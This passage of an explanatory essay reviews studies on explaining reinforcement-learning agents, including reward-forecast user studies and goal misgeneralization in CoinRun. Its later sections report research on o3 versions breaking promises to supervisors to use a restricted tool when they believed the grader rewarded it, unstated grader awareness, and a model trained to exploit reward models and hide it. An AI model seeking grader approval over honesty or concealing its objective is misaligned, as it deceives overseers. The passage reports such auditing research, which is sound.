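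Temporal Reward Decomposition replaces the Q-value with a list of $N+1$ numbers for each action. The first $N$ are the expected discounted rewards at each of the next $N$ steps, and the last is the expected total of all later ones. For the coins, with $N = 4$, the list is 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81. The numbers add up to the Q-value for the same reason that reward components do.

The program learns the list with a variation of Q-learning. Suppose the agent takes an action, receives a reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$. The program finds the best next action, $a'$, which is the one whose list has the highest total. It then moves each number in the list for the action just taken towards a target:

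$$y_0 = r, \qquad y_i = \gamma\, q_{i-1}(s',a') \;\text{ for } 0 < i < N, \qquad y_N = \gamma\left[q_{N-1}(s',a') + q_N(s',a')\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is the number in position $i$ of the list, counting from 0. A reward three steps ahead of the new state was four steps ahead of the old one, so the program moves each number one place later in the list and discounts it once more. One step along the coin path, the list is 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0. To get the list for the starting point, the program multiplies these numbers by 0.95, moves them one place later, and puts the reward just received (0) in front.

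Training the network only on the total didn't produce correct forecasts, presumably because many different lists have the same total. To save time, Towers and colleagues started from agents that were already good at three Atari games. A new network first learned from recordings of the old agent's play, with a penalty for choosing different actions, and then from 4 million steps of its own play. Its scores came close to the old agent's, but the forecasts describe the new agent, not the original.

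### Why the forecasts mostly failed

In the experiment with four goals, the forecasts clearly helped with only one of them. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis on the same work, gives the number of times people chose each answer:

| Agent's training goal | "Eat dots" | "Hunt" | "Survive" | "Lose a life" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
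| Eat dots | 31 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| Hunt | 27 | 31 | 24 | 15 |
| Survive | 42 | 27 | 27 | 6 |
| Lose a life | 10 | 16 | 24 | 51 |

Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the sign of the forecast. Even so, about half the answers about that agent were wrong. For the other three agents, people mostly avoided "lose a life" but couldn't tell the remaining goals apart. They named one of those three goals 275 times and were right 89 times, or 32%, about the same as guessing among three answers.

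Yet the forecasts should have been enough to distinguish these agents. According to Towers, the dot-eater earns a point every two or three steps, the hunter earns one every 20 to 30 steps, and the survivor earns half a point at every step. A perfect 40-step forecast would therefore show 13 to 20 peaks for the dot-eater, one or two for the hunter, and a flat line for the survivor. Real forecasts show these patterns less clearly because an agent's predictions are less certain for distant steps.

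Towers thinks participants lacked the technical knowledge to connect these patterns with the goals. That may be true, but some experience of AI apparently didn't help. The 39 participants who had it got 33.0% of answers right across all four kinds of explanation, compared with 36.2% for everyone else.

A forecast also doesn't show what the rewards are for, but reward bars do. Towers and colleagues suggest combining the two. In this test, though, a chart labelled "dots" would have revealed the agent's goal.

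### Misleading saliency maps

When people were shown saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for every agent. When the agent was trying to lose a life, people gave eating dots as its goal in 37 of 100 answers and the correct goal in 16. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the image people expect to matter for a goal differ from those that matter to the network, so people match the map to the wrong goal. A ghost also matters as much to an agent trying to get caught as to one trying to escape, so the map can look the same for both.

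However, some of these patterns could be due to chance. For the agent that ate dots, people chose the most common wrong answer only slightly more often than the right one (30 to 27). People were also reluctant to choose "lose a life" for any agent, and did so in only 75 of 400 answers.

People showed a similar bias with the descriptions of the next action. They got 46% of questions about the surviving agent right, but also chose "survive" 41% of the time for the agent that ate dots. In nine of the 20 situations, agents with different goals would have made the same move, so the description couldn't distinguish them.

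### Confidence and ratings

Participants said they were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and only about 38% of these were right. Their other answers were right about 31% of the time. After finishing the questions on each kind of explanation, they also rated it from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Confident answers | Share of these that were right | Rated ease | Rated understanding |
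|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 271 of 400 | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Next action | 220 of 400 | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 188 of 400 | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |
| Reward forecast | 180 of 400 | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |

People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only with the videos. With descriptions of the next action, people who were very confident were right 21% of the time. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between people's accuracy and their ratings of how easy an explanation was to use or how well they understood it. People rated the next-action descriptions almost as highly for understanding as the videos, but the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The forecasts got the lowest ratings, but people were second most accurate when using them.

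The study had no attention checks after the introduction, and some participants said the instructions or explanations were confusing. Both problems could have lowered accuracy, but confusion doesn't explain why participants were so often confident when they were wrong.

These results cast doubt on studies that judge explanations by ratings, including an earlier survey in Towers's own thesis. Researchers still use ratings. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) presents a program that graphs cause and effect in a strategy game, such as how building more barracks changes the number of soldiers. Eight experienced players gave it average ratings above 4 out of 5 on most questions. The paper also reports a small prediction test, in which players gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with the graphs and 4 out of 8 with scores for how much each feature of the game mattered. If the graphs made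 no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, but even this tiny test is more informative than the ratings.

### When the agent's goal isn't its training reward

Towers and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named the agent's training reward. This assumes that the agent pursues that reward, but a trained policy, unlike a planner, can end up with a different goal. Towers and colleagues did notice that their agents sometimes made poor moves for their supposed goals.

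The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent missed it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Running to the end had earned the same reward as seeking the coin on every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal.

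Placing the coin at random in some training levels made this failure less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading the coins over the last 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in new levels.

A language model can also learn to pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs during training. If the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves like one that follows the developers' intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of model by changing what models believe about the grader. It studies versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

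The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without it.

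The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the models broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please users, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please every time. They limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested.

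Reading what a model writes about its reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for such a test. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though the model never mentioned one.

Real auditors don't have a list of four possible goals to choose from either. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The model's developers had trained it to exploit flaws in the models that score answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues have released a replica of the model for testing auditing methods.

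### What a reward explanation can reveal about a trained policy

Suppose an auditor had a reward forecast for the CoinRun agent. On a training level, the coin is at the end, so a forecast that correctly showed a reward there would fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. On a level with the coin in the middle, a forecast that still showed the reward at the end would reveal the wrong goal. Reward explanations can therefore help find a wrong goal, but only if someone tries them in a situation where the possible goals lead to different behaviour.

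Whether the forecast explains the agent's choices depends on how the agent chooses actions. The agents that Towers and colleagues studied choose the action with the highest total forecast reward, so an error in the forecast can directly cause a bad move. Other agents use estimates of future reward only during training and choose actions with a separate policy. A forecast for one of these agents could correctly show that the reward is at the coin, even though the agent runs past it.

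An accurate forecast wouldn't settle the question about o3 either. If the grader rewards honesty, a model that values honesty and a model that seeks the grader's approval would both expect a high reward for keeping the promise, so the forecast wouldn't show which of them would break it under a different grader.
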